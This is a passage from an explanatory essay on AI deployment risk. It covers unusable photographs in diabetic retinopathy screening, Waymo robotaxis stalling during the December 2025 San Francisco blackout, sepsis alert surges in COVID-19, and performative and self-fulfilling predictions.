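The lighting, the workload and the slow connections were outside the software, and they persisted. Anyone who visited the clinics could have observed them. The designers may not have underestimated how often photographs would be unreadable, given the 20% assumption in the earlier study, but the automatic referral rule was practical only if rejections were uncommon. To its credit, Google found the problem in a supervised study rather than after a national launch, although Okolo argues that understanding the clinics' work better beforehand would have prevented it.

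The system also helped when it worked. Patients had waited up to ten weeks for a result, and the system could in principle give one in under ten minutes. Beede described a nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own and became even more effective with the system.

### The trial of 7,651 patients

A larger trial at nine primary care sites ran from December 2018 to March 2020. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, included 7,651 patients and compared the system with Thai retina specialists, who also read every photograph as a safety measure. The results are for disease that threatens a patient's sight:

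| | System | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 94.7% | 93.5% |
| Share of disease detected | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Share of other patients correctly cleared | 95.4% | 95.5% |

This is strong evidence that the system can read photographs from ordinary clinics about as well as specialists. The trial also excluded only under 4% of the people considered, including those whose eyes nobody could photograph and those with certain existing diagnoses.

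In the trial, 2,412 patients (31.5%) were referred. They included patients with ungradable photographs or poor eyesight, so the referral rate does not measure how common the disease was.

Retinal Physician, a magazine for eye specialists, reported in a 2026 review that the system rejected 8% to 39% of photographs in this trial. If the range reflects differences between sites, patients at the worst site were nearly five times as likely to have a photograph rejected as patients at the best. This would be another case of concentrated exposure that the overall accuracy doesn't show.

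### Who holds the camera

Clinics in richer countries have the same problem. Researchers at Temple University in Philadelphia compared photographs taken for AI screening at nine primary care practices and two specialist eye clinics. According to MDedge's *Study of AI for Retina Disease Finds Many Unusable Images* (2024), 42.5% of the photographs from primary care were ungradable, compared with 14.5% from the eye clinics.

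At the eye clinics, a photographer trained in eye imaging took the pictures, whereas in primary care medical assistants did. Some of the assistants' pictures showed an eyelid or the curtains. All the operators had been trained on the camera, so the lead researcher, Madelyn Class, suggested that some were rushed, out of practice or no longer interested. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the photographer, because 24% of patients at the eye clinics had more than mild retinopathy and only 13% in primary care did.

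Primary care clinics can take better photographs than these. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* (2026) reports that the trial that led US regulators to authorise a system called IDx-DR also took place in primary care, and that 96.1% of its 900 patients had gradable photographs. A developer who used that trial to predict the rate of ungradable photographs at Temple's practices would have expected about 4%, but the actual rate was 42.5%. Clinics in a trial have unusually strong reasons to take care over every photograph.

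Eye drops that widen the pupil also greatly reduce the number of ungradable photographs. In *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders* (2019), doctors photographed 700 patients with a handheld camera before and after giving the drops. The share of patients with at least one ungradable eye fell from 31.0% to 11.4%. A rate measured with drops would badly underestimate the rate in a clinic that doesn't use them.

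### How 95% becomes 81.5%

Suppose 1,000 people in a screening programme have the disease, and the system detects it in 95% of those with usable photographs. If 300 of them have unusable photographs, the system detects the disease in 665 of the other 700. It refers the 300 to a specialist. Half of them attend, and the specialist finds the disease in all 150. The programme has found 815 cases, or 81.5%, although a validation that excluded unusable photographs would correctly measure the software's detection rate as 95%.

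The developer could try to improve this in several ways:

| Change | Share of disease found |
|---|---|
| None | 81.5% |
| Software detects 99% of disease in usable photographs | 84.3% |
| Unusable photographs fall from 30% to 15% | 88.3% |
| Attendance rises from 50% to 80% | 90.5% |

Making the software almost perfect would help less than taking better photographs or providing a bus to the hospital. But a developer who looks just at the filtered accuracy would see an improvement only from the better software.

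With the same 95% detection and 50% attendance, a clinic in the Thai trial that rejected 8% of photographs would find 91% of disease, and one that rejected 39% would find 77%. At Temple, 58% of patients in primary care and 80% in the eye clinics had follow-up appointments. If those rates apply to patients with unusable photographs, the programme would find 79% of disease in primary care and 93% in the eye clinics.

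These calculations assume that disease is equally common among people with usable and unusable photographs. That may be too optimistic, because some conditions that spoil photographs become more common with age or illness. If disease were twice as common among people with unusable photographs, the 81.5% would fall to 74%.

### Patients with incomplete records

A validation study can exclude patients before anyone looks at a photograph. The 2018 validation was part of a study that followed patients over two years, so it included only those who had photographs from both 2015 and 2017. Thailand's programme screened fewer than half of people with diabetes each year. If attendance in the two years were unrelated, fewer than a quarter of them would have qualified. The true share is probably higher because some people attend regularly, but regular attenders are also the least likely to resemble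 patients whom the programme seldom reaches.

The 7,517 patients in that validation therefore had better access to screening than many of the people the system was meant to help. People who have missed years of screening may have more advanced disease. This gap probably did little to distort the accuracy figure, since in the 2018 validation the algorithm flagged for referral about 95% of photographs showing the most advanced form. The sample is much less useful for estimating how often such patients produce unusable photographs or manage to attend a referral.

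Incomplete histories matter more when software reads medical records instead of pictures. Imagine a program that offers extra care to anyone with three emergency admissions in a year. A patient with two admissions at each of two hospitals has had four, but if the hospitals do not share records, neither program flags her. Someone who lives too far from a hospital to go at all may appear to be in perfect health. This is a record gap like the missing journeys in the Child Benefit data, except that here the missing event makes a person look well. If the developer validates the program only on patients with complete histories, both people also disappear from the test. (A program can also change later records by changing whom doctors examine.)

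*Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* (2022), a comment by Yuan and Lee published with the Thai trial, lists the lack of universal electronic health records among the practical problems with no validated solution.

Software can also fail to give a result when part of a patient's file is missing. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (2025) found that missing images prevented IDx-DR from analysing 7.8% of patients and another system, RetCAD, from analysing 5.7%. IDx-DR requires two images of each eye, so it cannot screen a person with one eye. RetCAD can analyse a single eye and accepts between one and eight images of it.

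### What had improved by 2026

Independent tests now come much closer to the conditions of routine use. Retinal Physician describes a 2025 evaluation of eight commercial systems on 201,438 consecutive routine screening visits in London. The systems detected between 95.8% and 99.5% of the most advanced disease, and results were largely consistent across age, sex, ethnicity and deprivation. The systems differed far more in how often they wrongly flagged people with no visible disease, from 4.3% to 61.4%.

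Unlike the Thai clinics, the English programme routinely uses eye drops, and in the setup that researchers evaluated, a human grader checks every visit that the software flags. A false alarm therefore takes some of the grader's time but doesn't automatically send the patient to a hospital.

There is also better evidence that fast results help patients reach care. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* (2026) describes a randomised trial in Rwanda in which 51.5% of patients attended referral appointments after an immediate AI result, compared with 39.6% after a delayed human one. In the worked example, the same increase in attendance would raise the share of disease found from 78% to 82%. The Rwandan figures also suggest that assuming half of patients attend is not too pessimistic.

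In a US trial of young people with diabetes, everyone offered AI screening during a diabetes appointment completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those given a conventional referral. Although the AI screening gave immediate results, only 64% of those with abnormal results went on to see an eye specialist.

Google's system has become faster and more widely available. Google Research states that patients can now get a diagnosis in as little as two minutes through its partners. Google had counted more than 600,000 screenings worldwide by about late 2024. Wang (2025), the head of Google Thailand, announced a plan for about one million free screenings in underserved Thai communities over ten years. If the system rejected 8% of those patients' photographs, about 80,000 people would need another examination, and at 39%, about 390,000 would. The total number of screenings is therefore a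 poor guide to how many people will get a usable result. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist* still lists image quality and the capacity to treat referred patients as important constraints.

### When rejecting a photograph is a safety feature

Developers can reply that a system should reject photographs it cannot read, because if it guesses, it might tell a patient with serious disease that their eyes are healthy. The 2018 validation supports this. Specialists reviewed 603 photographs that the algorithm had rejected and a human grader had accepted, and they concluded that the algorithm was right to reject 547 (91%). The nurses who thought a rejected photograph looked fine may often have been wrong.

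A low rejection rate can mean that software is grading images it should reject. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) reports that human graders in India judged 50 of 686 eyes ungradable, while the software rejected only four. Of those 50 eyes, 21 had cataracts, which cloud the lens and obscure the view of the back of the eye. The software rejected none of the eyes with cataracts. Some of the extra results behind its 99.5% success rate may therefore be unreliable, though a developer could present that rate as progress since the Thai field study.

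How strictly a system should reject poor photographs depends on who looks at them next. *Beyond Blur* (2026) sets its threshold to accept at least 90% of usable skin photographs. A doctor examines whatever passes, so a bad photograph mainly wastes the doctor's time, while rejecting a good one may restrict a patient's access to care. The same reasoning does not apply to an eye-screening system if no human checks its all-clear results, because a bad photograph that gets through can leave disease undiscovered until the next screening.

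Rejecting a photograph can lead to an unnecessary trip even when the photograph really is unreadable. About 12% of the gradable photographs in the 2018 validation showed disease that needed referral. If the rate were similar among rejected photographs, automatic referral would send roughly seven people without such disease for every person with it. The specialist review that Beede's team introduced can spare some of them the trip, if a specialist has time to do it.

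Retaking a poor photograph immediately costs even less. The smartphone system in *Real-world evaluation of smartphone-based artificial intelligence to screen for diabetic retinopathy* (2023) can ask the operator to do this while the patient is still there. The researchers did not use this function in their study, so it doesn't show how many photographs a second attempt would make usable. The 2019 handheld-camera study counted any photograph that showed disease serious enough to refer as gradable, however poor the rest of it was. This rule is useful because a blurred photograph can reveal disease even when it is not clear enough to rule it out.

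Rejecting an unreadable photograph protects the patient if it leads to a retake, a specialist's review or a referral the patient can realistically attend. If the patient cannot reach the hospital, rejection prevents a false all-clear but leaves the disease undetected, and the programme should count that patient as a missed case.

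## Many systems meeting the same rare situation at once

Correlated exposure occurs when many users or machines encounter the same situation at once. For example, when a power cut turns off a district's traffic signals, the self-driving cars there all start encountering dark signals at about the same time. A blurred photograph in one clinic, by contrast, doesn't make photographs in other clinics harder to read.

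The risk formula adds up the harm from each failure as if that harm did not depend on how many other failures happen at the same time. Suppose each car in a fleet of 800 gets stuck for ten minutes once every 100 days. If the failures are unrelated, about eight cars get stuck each day, rarely two at once, and other drivers go around them. If a single event causes all the failures, no cars get stuck for 99 days, and then all 800 get stuck together on the hundredth. Both cases produce 800 failures in 100 days, but 800 cars stuck at once can block a city's main roads to ambulances.

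When exposure is concentrated, the average doesn't show who bears the harm, but it still gives the right total. The total can be wrong when exposure is correlated, because an engineer who rates severity by picturing one stuck car will underestimate the harm from many cars stuck at once.

### Backups that fail for the same reason

In a common-cause failure, one event makes several parts of a system fail. Suppose a system has two backups that each fail in 1% of uses. If the failures are independent, both backups fail together once in 10,000 uses (1% × 1%). But if a tenth of each backup's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a flood in the room that houses them, that cause alone makes them fail together once in 1,000 uses.

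| Backups | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, if a tenth of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Two | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 925 |
| Three | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |

A third backup makes independent failures a hundred times rarer but barely changes the right-hand column. Moving one backup to another room would help much more.

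Cars in a fleet resemble backups in the same room because they run the same software. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* argues that this undermines any safety case that treats failures as random and independent. The events that trigger a defect can also reach many cars together, for example when the clocks change, a blizzard arrives or attackers exploit a security flaw in a coordinated way. (Such clustering also makes statistical estimates less certain.)

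Koopman, Kane and Black also argue that developers who plan to fix edge cases as they appear are assuming that few people will be harmed between the first failure and the repair. If one car a day meets the situation and a repair takes three days, about three more cars will meet it in the meantime. If a storm puts 500 cars in the situation in one afternoon, all 500 encounters may be over before an engineer reads the first report. Koopman and his coauthors compare this to a "zero-day" attack, in which hackers use a flaw before anyone has had time to fix it.

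The argument describes what could happen but gives no data on how often it does. An advantage of shared software is that one update can fix every car. But an update usually comes after the event, so during it a company depends on its emergency procedures.

### San Francisco on 20 December 2025

On that Saturday, a fire at a substation of the electricity company PG&E cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, nearly a third of the city, and many traffic signals went dark. Of Waymo's roughly 1,000 robotaxis in San Francisco, 829 drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

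Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, as a human driver should. Sometimes a car also sends a request to a remote assistance agent, a person who confirms that it is safe to proceed but doesn't drive the car. The car waits for the agent's answer, which usually comes soon.

Most of the times below come from two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which authorises robotaxi companies to carry passengers. Waymo (2026) submitted one. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (2026) submitted the other, for itself and for the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

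| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | First reports of dark signals |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power, and city dispatchers start calling its hotline |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual number |
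| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car delays its arrival by 40 minutes |
| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, where a Waymo car blocks one of their vehicles |
| 5:53 p.m. | A dispatcher asking Waymo to move that car is still on hold |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |

During the outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area. Even if all those stops had been at dark signals, the cars would have stopped that long at fewer than one in four signals. The true share was lower because Waymo's count includes stops for congestion and other drivers' behaviour.

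More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, somebody had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases, although some of these cars were parked out of the way of traffic. Waymo hasn't told the city how long cars obstructed traffic, so a two-minute stop and a forty-minute stop count equally in the published total.

The city's records contain 42 incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a stalled Waymo car blocked a bus or other public transport vehicle, once for 41 minutes. The city thinks its count is too low because its employees were too busy to write reports. But some of the increase could come from residents noticing the cars more than usual that evening.

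The blackout that stopped the cars also made each obstruction more harmful, because more fire engines and ambulances needed to get past. The city received 3,978 emergency calls that day, compared with an average of 2,785, and the fire department received 801 calls for service in 24 hours, compared with 507. Some calls came from people trapped in lifts.

### Why a short delay became a long one

Suppose a company's agents can answer requests from 10 cars a minute. As long as fewer cars call, none waits long. If 20 call each minute, the queue grows by 10 a minute and reaches 300 cars after half an hour. The next car to join will wait half an hour.

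| Requests a minute | Cars waiting after half an hour | Wait for the next car |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Few or none | Usually short |
| 12 | 60 | 6 minutes |
| 20 | 300 | 30 minutes |

Going from 8 requests a minute to 12 is only a 50% increase, but it turns a queue that clears into one that keeps growing. A test with a few cars would not reveal this, because a few cars cannot send enough requests.

The queue also outlasts the surge. If requests fall from 20 a minute back to 8, the agents reduce the backlog by 2 a minute, so clearing 300 requests takes two and a half hours. If the company stops new requests altogether, clearing the backlog takes half an hour. San Francisco received the most incident reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. A lingering backlog could explain this timing, but so could hundreds of cars driving back to their depots past dark signals.

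Unlike the queue in the example, a real queue levels off as more of the fleet stops, because a car that is already waiting doesn't send more requests. In a fleet of 829 cars, a queue of 300 would mean more than a third were standing still.

In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is one agent for every 43 cars. If Waymo had the same number on duty during the blackout and they had helped only the cars in the affected area, each would have had about 12 cars, but they also had to help cars in other cities.

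Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The mayor himself eventually contacted the company's chief executive.

Waymo said that the cars' requests got through but too many came at once. This fits the timing better than a lost mobile connection, which some experts had first suspected, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*. Traffic signals had been dark for about five hours before the requests surged, and most cars later drove on by themselves. Philip Koopman, quoted by Fortune (2025), also thought the cars' software had not failed and called the event an "operational management failure".

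### Robotaxis stuck behind robotaxis

Photographs from that evening show some Waymo cars blocking others. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, discusses these scenes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. He suspects that companies in this industry are poor at sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, which would make delays longer than the shortage of agents alone would cause.

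For example, an agent who answers requests in order of arrival might clear a car that is stuck behind a robotaxi still waiting for its own answer. If this happens with a quarter of the answers and those cars have to ask again, the agents in the example give only 7.5 useful answers a minute, and the backlog after half an hour is 375 instead of 300. Answering the front car first would avoid the waste, but the software would have to know which cars are blocking which. Smith points out that this is difficult if the company treats every car as independent.

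Smith presented this as speculation, and Waymo has not confirmed it. A quarter of the 42 incidents in the city's records did involve more than one driverless car. Waymo has since told the city that it created a system to prioritize problems.

### Did Waymo treat the blackout as rare?

Waymo had programmed its cars to handle dark signals. But it introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment, when it had fewer cars, and found that they worked in smaller outages. After the blackout, it said it was changing them to match its "current scale". It seems not to have allowed for hundreds of cars meeting dark signals during the same evening.

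On that reading, the environment produced the situation, because the power grid is outside the system and fails from time to time. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Axios that the blackout was "not an edge case" because California often loses power. The city also had an earlier warning about the hotline. During an emergency on 8 June 2025, dispatchers called it five times, for 38 minutes in all, and got no effective response until the mayor sent a text message.

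Waymo argues that an outage this large was unusual. City officials had advised residents to stay at home, and police officers had to direct traffic at intersections. Waymo also told a city hearing that it kept the service running because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations, and that PG&E's estimates of when power would return were too optimistic, as The Voice of San Francisco reported. These points help explain the hour between the surge in requests and the suspension, but not why Waymo had no automatic warning that requests were surging, which it added afterwards.

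### What Waymo changed

Waymo can now mark a region as having a blackout, so cars there can cross at dark signals without first contacting an agent (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). In the queue example, this would reduce the number of requests, which is cheaper than employing twice as many agents who would have little to do on an ordinary day.

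The change carries a risk. Waymo introduced the confirmation to keep cars from entering an intersection when they should not, and cars will now cross without that check when other drivers are also confused. Waiting is cautious for a single car but can be more dangerous when several hundred cars do it at once, so the best rule depends on how many others are in the same position. Waymo says its cars recognised dark signals correctly in the vast majority of cases, which supports the change, but it has not published an error rate for crossings without confirmation.

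The company also promised better training for the people who answer the hotline. At the hearing in March 2026, it declined to say when it would have enough capacity to answer faster.

### The earthquake argument

Critics are more worried about what the blackout implies for a larger disaster. Koopman argues that regulators should require a company that handles a blackout badly to prove it can handle an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. An earthquake could cut the power, start fires and block the streets with rubble. It could also disable the mobile network, leaving cars unable to reach an agent, however many were on duty.

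San Francisco's transport agency adds that gas leaks and damaged roads are foreseeable after an earthquake, and that stalled cars could block evacuation routes. In a separate filing, the agency warned about new models without a steering wheel or pedals (San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency, 2026). In December, firefighters could get into a stalled car and drive it away, but they would need a tow truck to move one without these controls.

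The blackout can't show how the cars would behave in an earthquake. Human drivers also abandon cars and block roads in disasters, so the useful comparison would be between a city with robotaxis and the same city without them, but nobody has made it. Waymo told the CPUC that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues for new rules to address. But marking a blackout region only helps the cars deal with dark traffic signals. In an earthquake they would need help with many other things, and Waymo could mark the region only if it could still communicate with the cars.

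Events on 4 July 2026 support the critics on this narrower point. More than 100,000 people came to see fireworks in San Francisco, and Waymo cars again contributed to gridlock. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026), the mayor said in a letter to the state that controls meant to let emergency workers move the cars had reportedly failed. He asked for proof that driverless fleets can cope with large incidents. Waymo was not the only cause, since the city's transport agency apologised for its own failures that day. Still, the crowd was known in advance and affected many cars at once, and a repair designed for power cuts did not prevent the trouble.

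Koopman and Cummings both want companies to meet extra requirements once their fleets exceed a certain size. The city similarly asks for emergency plans that grow with the fleet. Fleet size matters because twice as many cars in a blackout would add about twice as many requests to the queue. A company that doubled its fleet and made each car half as likely to need help on an ordinary day might see no reason to hire more staff. It could still be overwhelmed in a blackout if the improvement did not apply there.

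### What regulators have done since

No regulator appears to have published a finding on who was at fault in the blackout. At first, the CPUC could not get Waymo to say publicly how many cars had stopped. Waymo's lawyer called the number a trade secret at a conference on 9 January 2026, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo disclosed the number three weeks later.

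The CPUC's staff later asked Waymo how it protects passengers in major disruptions. In August they found the answer "responsive" and approved a larger service area (Huneycutt, 2026, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*). San Diego's public transport operator had objected, citing the blackout. The staff replied that the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) is responsible for whether the cars operate safely on the road. The approval therefore means that Waymo's passenger safety plan covered the required subjects, not that anyone tested how it would work in a blackout.

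The DMV adopted new rules in April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists several that bear on what happened in December. Companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds, and they must direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official request. They must report when cars become immobilised, and the DMV can limit the size of a fleet when public safety requires it. The announcement also mentions qualifications and training for remote staff, but no minimum number of them. Some of the rules take effect in stages. (The order that stopped Waymo from using California freeways in November 2026 concerned construction zones, as KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reported.)

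In July 2026, the national road safety regulator, NHTSA, complained of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews (NHTSA, *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*). Its letter rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare edge cases, according to The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*. The letter covers the whole industry and does not assess the blackout. Later that month, a member of Congress from the San Francisco area proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis out of the way of emergency crews (Pho, 2026, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*).

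US Senator Markey asked seven companies how often remote staff help their cars, and they refused to say (Markey, 2026). Without knowing the ordinary rate of requests, outsiders such as cities still cannot predict the next backlog or calculate how large a surge the staff could absorb.

### Sepsis alerts in the first wave of COVID-19

Hospital staff also have limited capacity, and in early 2020 the pandemic tested it in many hospitals within a few weeks. Many US hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, an AI system that looks for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, the percentage chance that they will develop sepsis in the next six hours. At the University of Michigan, a score of 6 triggers an alert.

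Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts in four health systems from November 2019 to April 2020. They used a threshold of 6 everywhere, allowed at most one alert per patient per day, and lined up the data by each system's first COVID-19 case:

| Week, relative to the first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts a day | Share of patients with an alert |
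|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Daily alerts rose by 43% between three weeks before and three weeks after, while the number of patients fell by 35%. A nurse caring for the same number of patients as before would on average have received more than twice as many alerts.

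Hospitals had cancelled planned operations to make room for COVID-19 patients. People who come in for planned surgery are usually less ill and less likely to trigger an alert, so their absence raises the share of patients with alerts, but it can't raise the number of alerts. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered one, the remaining 6,634 would still have had 953 alerts a day, or 14%. The most likely explanation for the other 410 alerts a day is that the patients who filled the beds were sicker, which Wong and colleagues also suggest.

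The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said the number had felt "untenable" to the nurses, according to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. The counts are consistent with the nurses' reports, but the study did not measure how tired the nurses were of alerts or how they responded.

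It did not measure accuracy either, so these figures don't show how many of the extra alerts were correct. The model may have performed worse on patients with a new disease, which would be a case of distribution shift, or it may have worked as intended and found more people in danger. Many alerts at a threshold of 6 will be false alarms either way, because the model estimates that a patient who just reaches it has only a 6% chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours. Wong and colleagues add that even correct alerts may have had limited use, because hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis and COVID-19 is a viral disease.

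Singh called the pandemic a "black swan", an extreme event that people do not expect. The pandemic is a weaker example of an environment-generated situation than the blackout, because nobody could have usefully estimated when a new virus would fill the wards. But a hospital could have estimated the load without predicting a pandemic, by counting the alerts among its sickest existing patients and considering what would happen if every bed held someone like them.

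### One bottleneck, two remedies

In both cases, there were enough people to respond to the computer's messages on an ordinary day. Nurses could deal with alerts for 9% of patients, and agents could confirm an occasional crossing. But the event that multiplied the messages also gave people more urgent work, in the wards or the city's dispatch centre. A test of one car or one patient would not reveal either problem, however realistic it was.

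Unanswered requests from Waymo cars were more likely to lead to further requests than ignored sepsis alerts were to lead to further alerts. A Waymo car that got no answer stayed in the road, where it could delay other cars that then needed help themselves. A sepsis alert that a nurse ignored did not make another patient trigger one, though the neglected patient could become sicker and need more care later.

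The types of evidence also differ. City records and Waymo's own data document blocked streets and a delayed ambulance, while the hospital study counted messages and did not determine whether they harmed anyone.

Waymo could more easily justify turning off the messages because its cars already had a rule for crossing dark intersections and could follow it without an agent. In Michigan, the pause gave nurses more time but withdrew correct warnings along with false ones. The study did not check which warnings were correct, so it cannot show whether the pause delayed any patient's treatment.

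## Situations that change because the system is in use

Some situations become more or less common because the system is in use. A robotaxi that always stops for pedestrians gives them a reason to step out in front of it. A medical warning that prevents a death also keeps that death out of the records that developers will later use to retrain the software. In such cases engineers cannot treat exposure as a fixed number in the risk formula, because it depends on the system whose risk they are calculating.

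These situations only partly meet the four conditions for being environment-generated. People's reactions happen outside the system, but the system prompts them. Nobody can observe these reactions until people have the system to react to, although developers can sometimes predict them from what people stand to gain.

### Endogenous risk and the Millennium Bridge

In *Endogenous Risk*, Danielsson and Shin (2002) distinguish shocks that arrive from outside a system, such as a storm, from shocks that the system generates and amplifies. Their subject is finance, but they begin with London's Millennium Bridge, which swayed so violently when it opened on 10 June 2000 that some pedestrians clung to the rails. It soon closed for more than 18 months.

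Each walker pushes slightly left and then right about once a second, the frequency at which the bridge swayed most readily. If people walk independently, most of the pushes cancel out, and the chance that a thousand people walk in step is practically zero. Danielsson and Shin presume that this is why the engineers ignored the possibility. But people adjust their stance when the ground moves, and on a moving bridge they all adjust at the same time, which makes the bridge sway more. Danielsson and Shin argue that with enough people and a gust of wind, the probability of walking in step is close to one.

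Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021) later corrected part of this account in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*, finding that the swaying can start without people falling into step. Either way, the danger came from the walkers and the bridge together, so a calculation about the walkers alone would not have shown it.

Danielsson and Shin's main financial example is the stock market crash of 1987. Many investors followed portfolio insurance, a mechanical rule for selling shares as prices fell. The rule is harmless when one small investor follows it, but by 1987 formal programmes covered about $100 billion, or 3% of the market. Prices fell by about 10% between 14 and 16 October, which meant sales of $12 billion under the rule. Investors had sold only about $4 billion by the weekend, so much of the selling was still to come when the market opened on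 Monday 19 October, the day of the crash. Danielsson and Shin compare conventional risk models to roulette, where bets do not affect the wheel, and real markets to poker.

### When the data depend on the model

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this idea a mathematical form for machine learning. Ordinary training assumes that cases come from a fixed distribution, D, and looks for the model with the smallest average error on it. Perdomo and colleagues replace D with D(θ), where θ stands for the numbers that define the model. The distribution of the data is now a function of the model in use. The quantity to minimise is the performative risk:

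PR(θ) = average error of model θ on cases drawn from D(θ)

Changing the model's parameters θ changes both its predictions and the cases it encounters, so a model can be good in two senses. A stable model has the smallest error of any model on the data that result from its own use, so retraining on those data gives the same model again. An optimal model has the smallest error when each candidate is judged on the data that its own use would produce.

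Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic can describe loans. Suppose half of a bank's applicants are high-risk and half are low-risk. If the bank treated everyone alike, 70% of the first group and 30% of the second would default. But the bank charges higher interest to people it expects to default, which makes default more likely. For each percentage point by which a prediction exceeds 50%, the default rate rises by 0.2 points, and for each point below 50% it falls by 0.2 points. For the high-risk group, this gives:

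| Model | Predicted default rate | Actual rate once the bank acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Initial guess | 50% | 70% |
| Trained once | 70% | 74% |
| Retrained | 74% | 74.8% |
| Stable | 75% | 75% |
| Optimal | 83.3% | 76.7% |

The stable model's predictions are exactly right, yet its average squared error is 0.1875, higher than the optimal model's 0.1833. The optimal model exaggerates the risk, which pushes more high-risk borrowers into default and makes the outcomes easier to predict. "Optimal" here refers to prediction error, not to what is good for borrowers.

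Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the measure of error is mathematically well behaved and small changes to the model cause sufficiently small changes in the data. Under similar conditions, stable and optimal models are close together. Without those conditions, retraining may never converge. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) stress that a stable model can be far from optimal and seek ways to find the optimal one directly.

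The original theory also assumes that a model produces the same data whenever somebody deploys it. It therefore doesn't account for people who gradually learn how a system behaves, such as pedestrians who become familiar with robotaxis over a year.

### Accurate predictions that harm patients

In medicine, a prediction can come true because doctors act on it. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, give a hypothetical example about radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so a medical centre wants to stop giving it to patients who will not live long enough to benefit. With invented numbers for 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones, the example works like this:

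1. At first, the centre treats everyone. After six months, 60 of the patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 of those with fast-growing tumours are alive.
2. Researchers train a model on these records. It correctly predicts survival of 60% for the first group and 40% for the second.
3. The centre decides to treat only patients whose predicted survival is above 50%, so people with fast-growing tumours no longer receive radiotherapy.
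4. Radiotherapy had been helping exactly those people, because fast-growing tumours respond better to it. Only 20 of them now survive for six months. In the other group, where the treatment has no effect on survival, 60 still do.

The new policy causes 20 deaths within six months, but the model's score on a standard test improves. The test pairs a patient who survived with one who died and checks whether the model gave the survivor the better chance of survival, with ties counting as half. The model scores 60% before the change and 71% afterwards because the difference in survival between the two groups has grown.

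Another test is whether the predicted percentages match what happens. The model does fail this one, because it predicted 40% survival for people with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. But a helpful model can also fail it, for example by leading doctors to treat people who would otherwise have died. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model whose percentages are right both before and after deployment has either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference.

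Retraining would stop the alarm without helping anyone. A model trained on the new records would predict 20% survival for the second group, the centre would continue to withhold treatment, and 20% would survive. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model stable.

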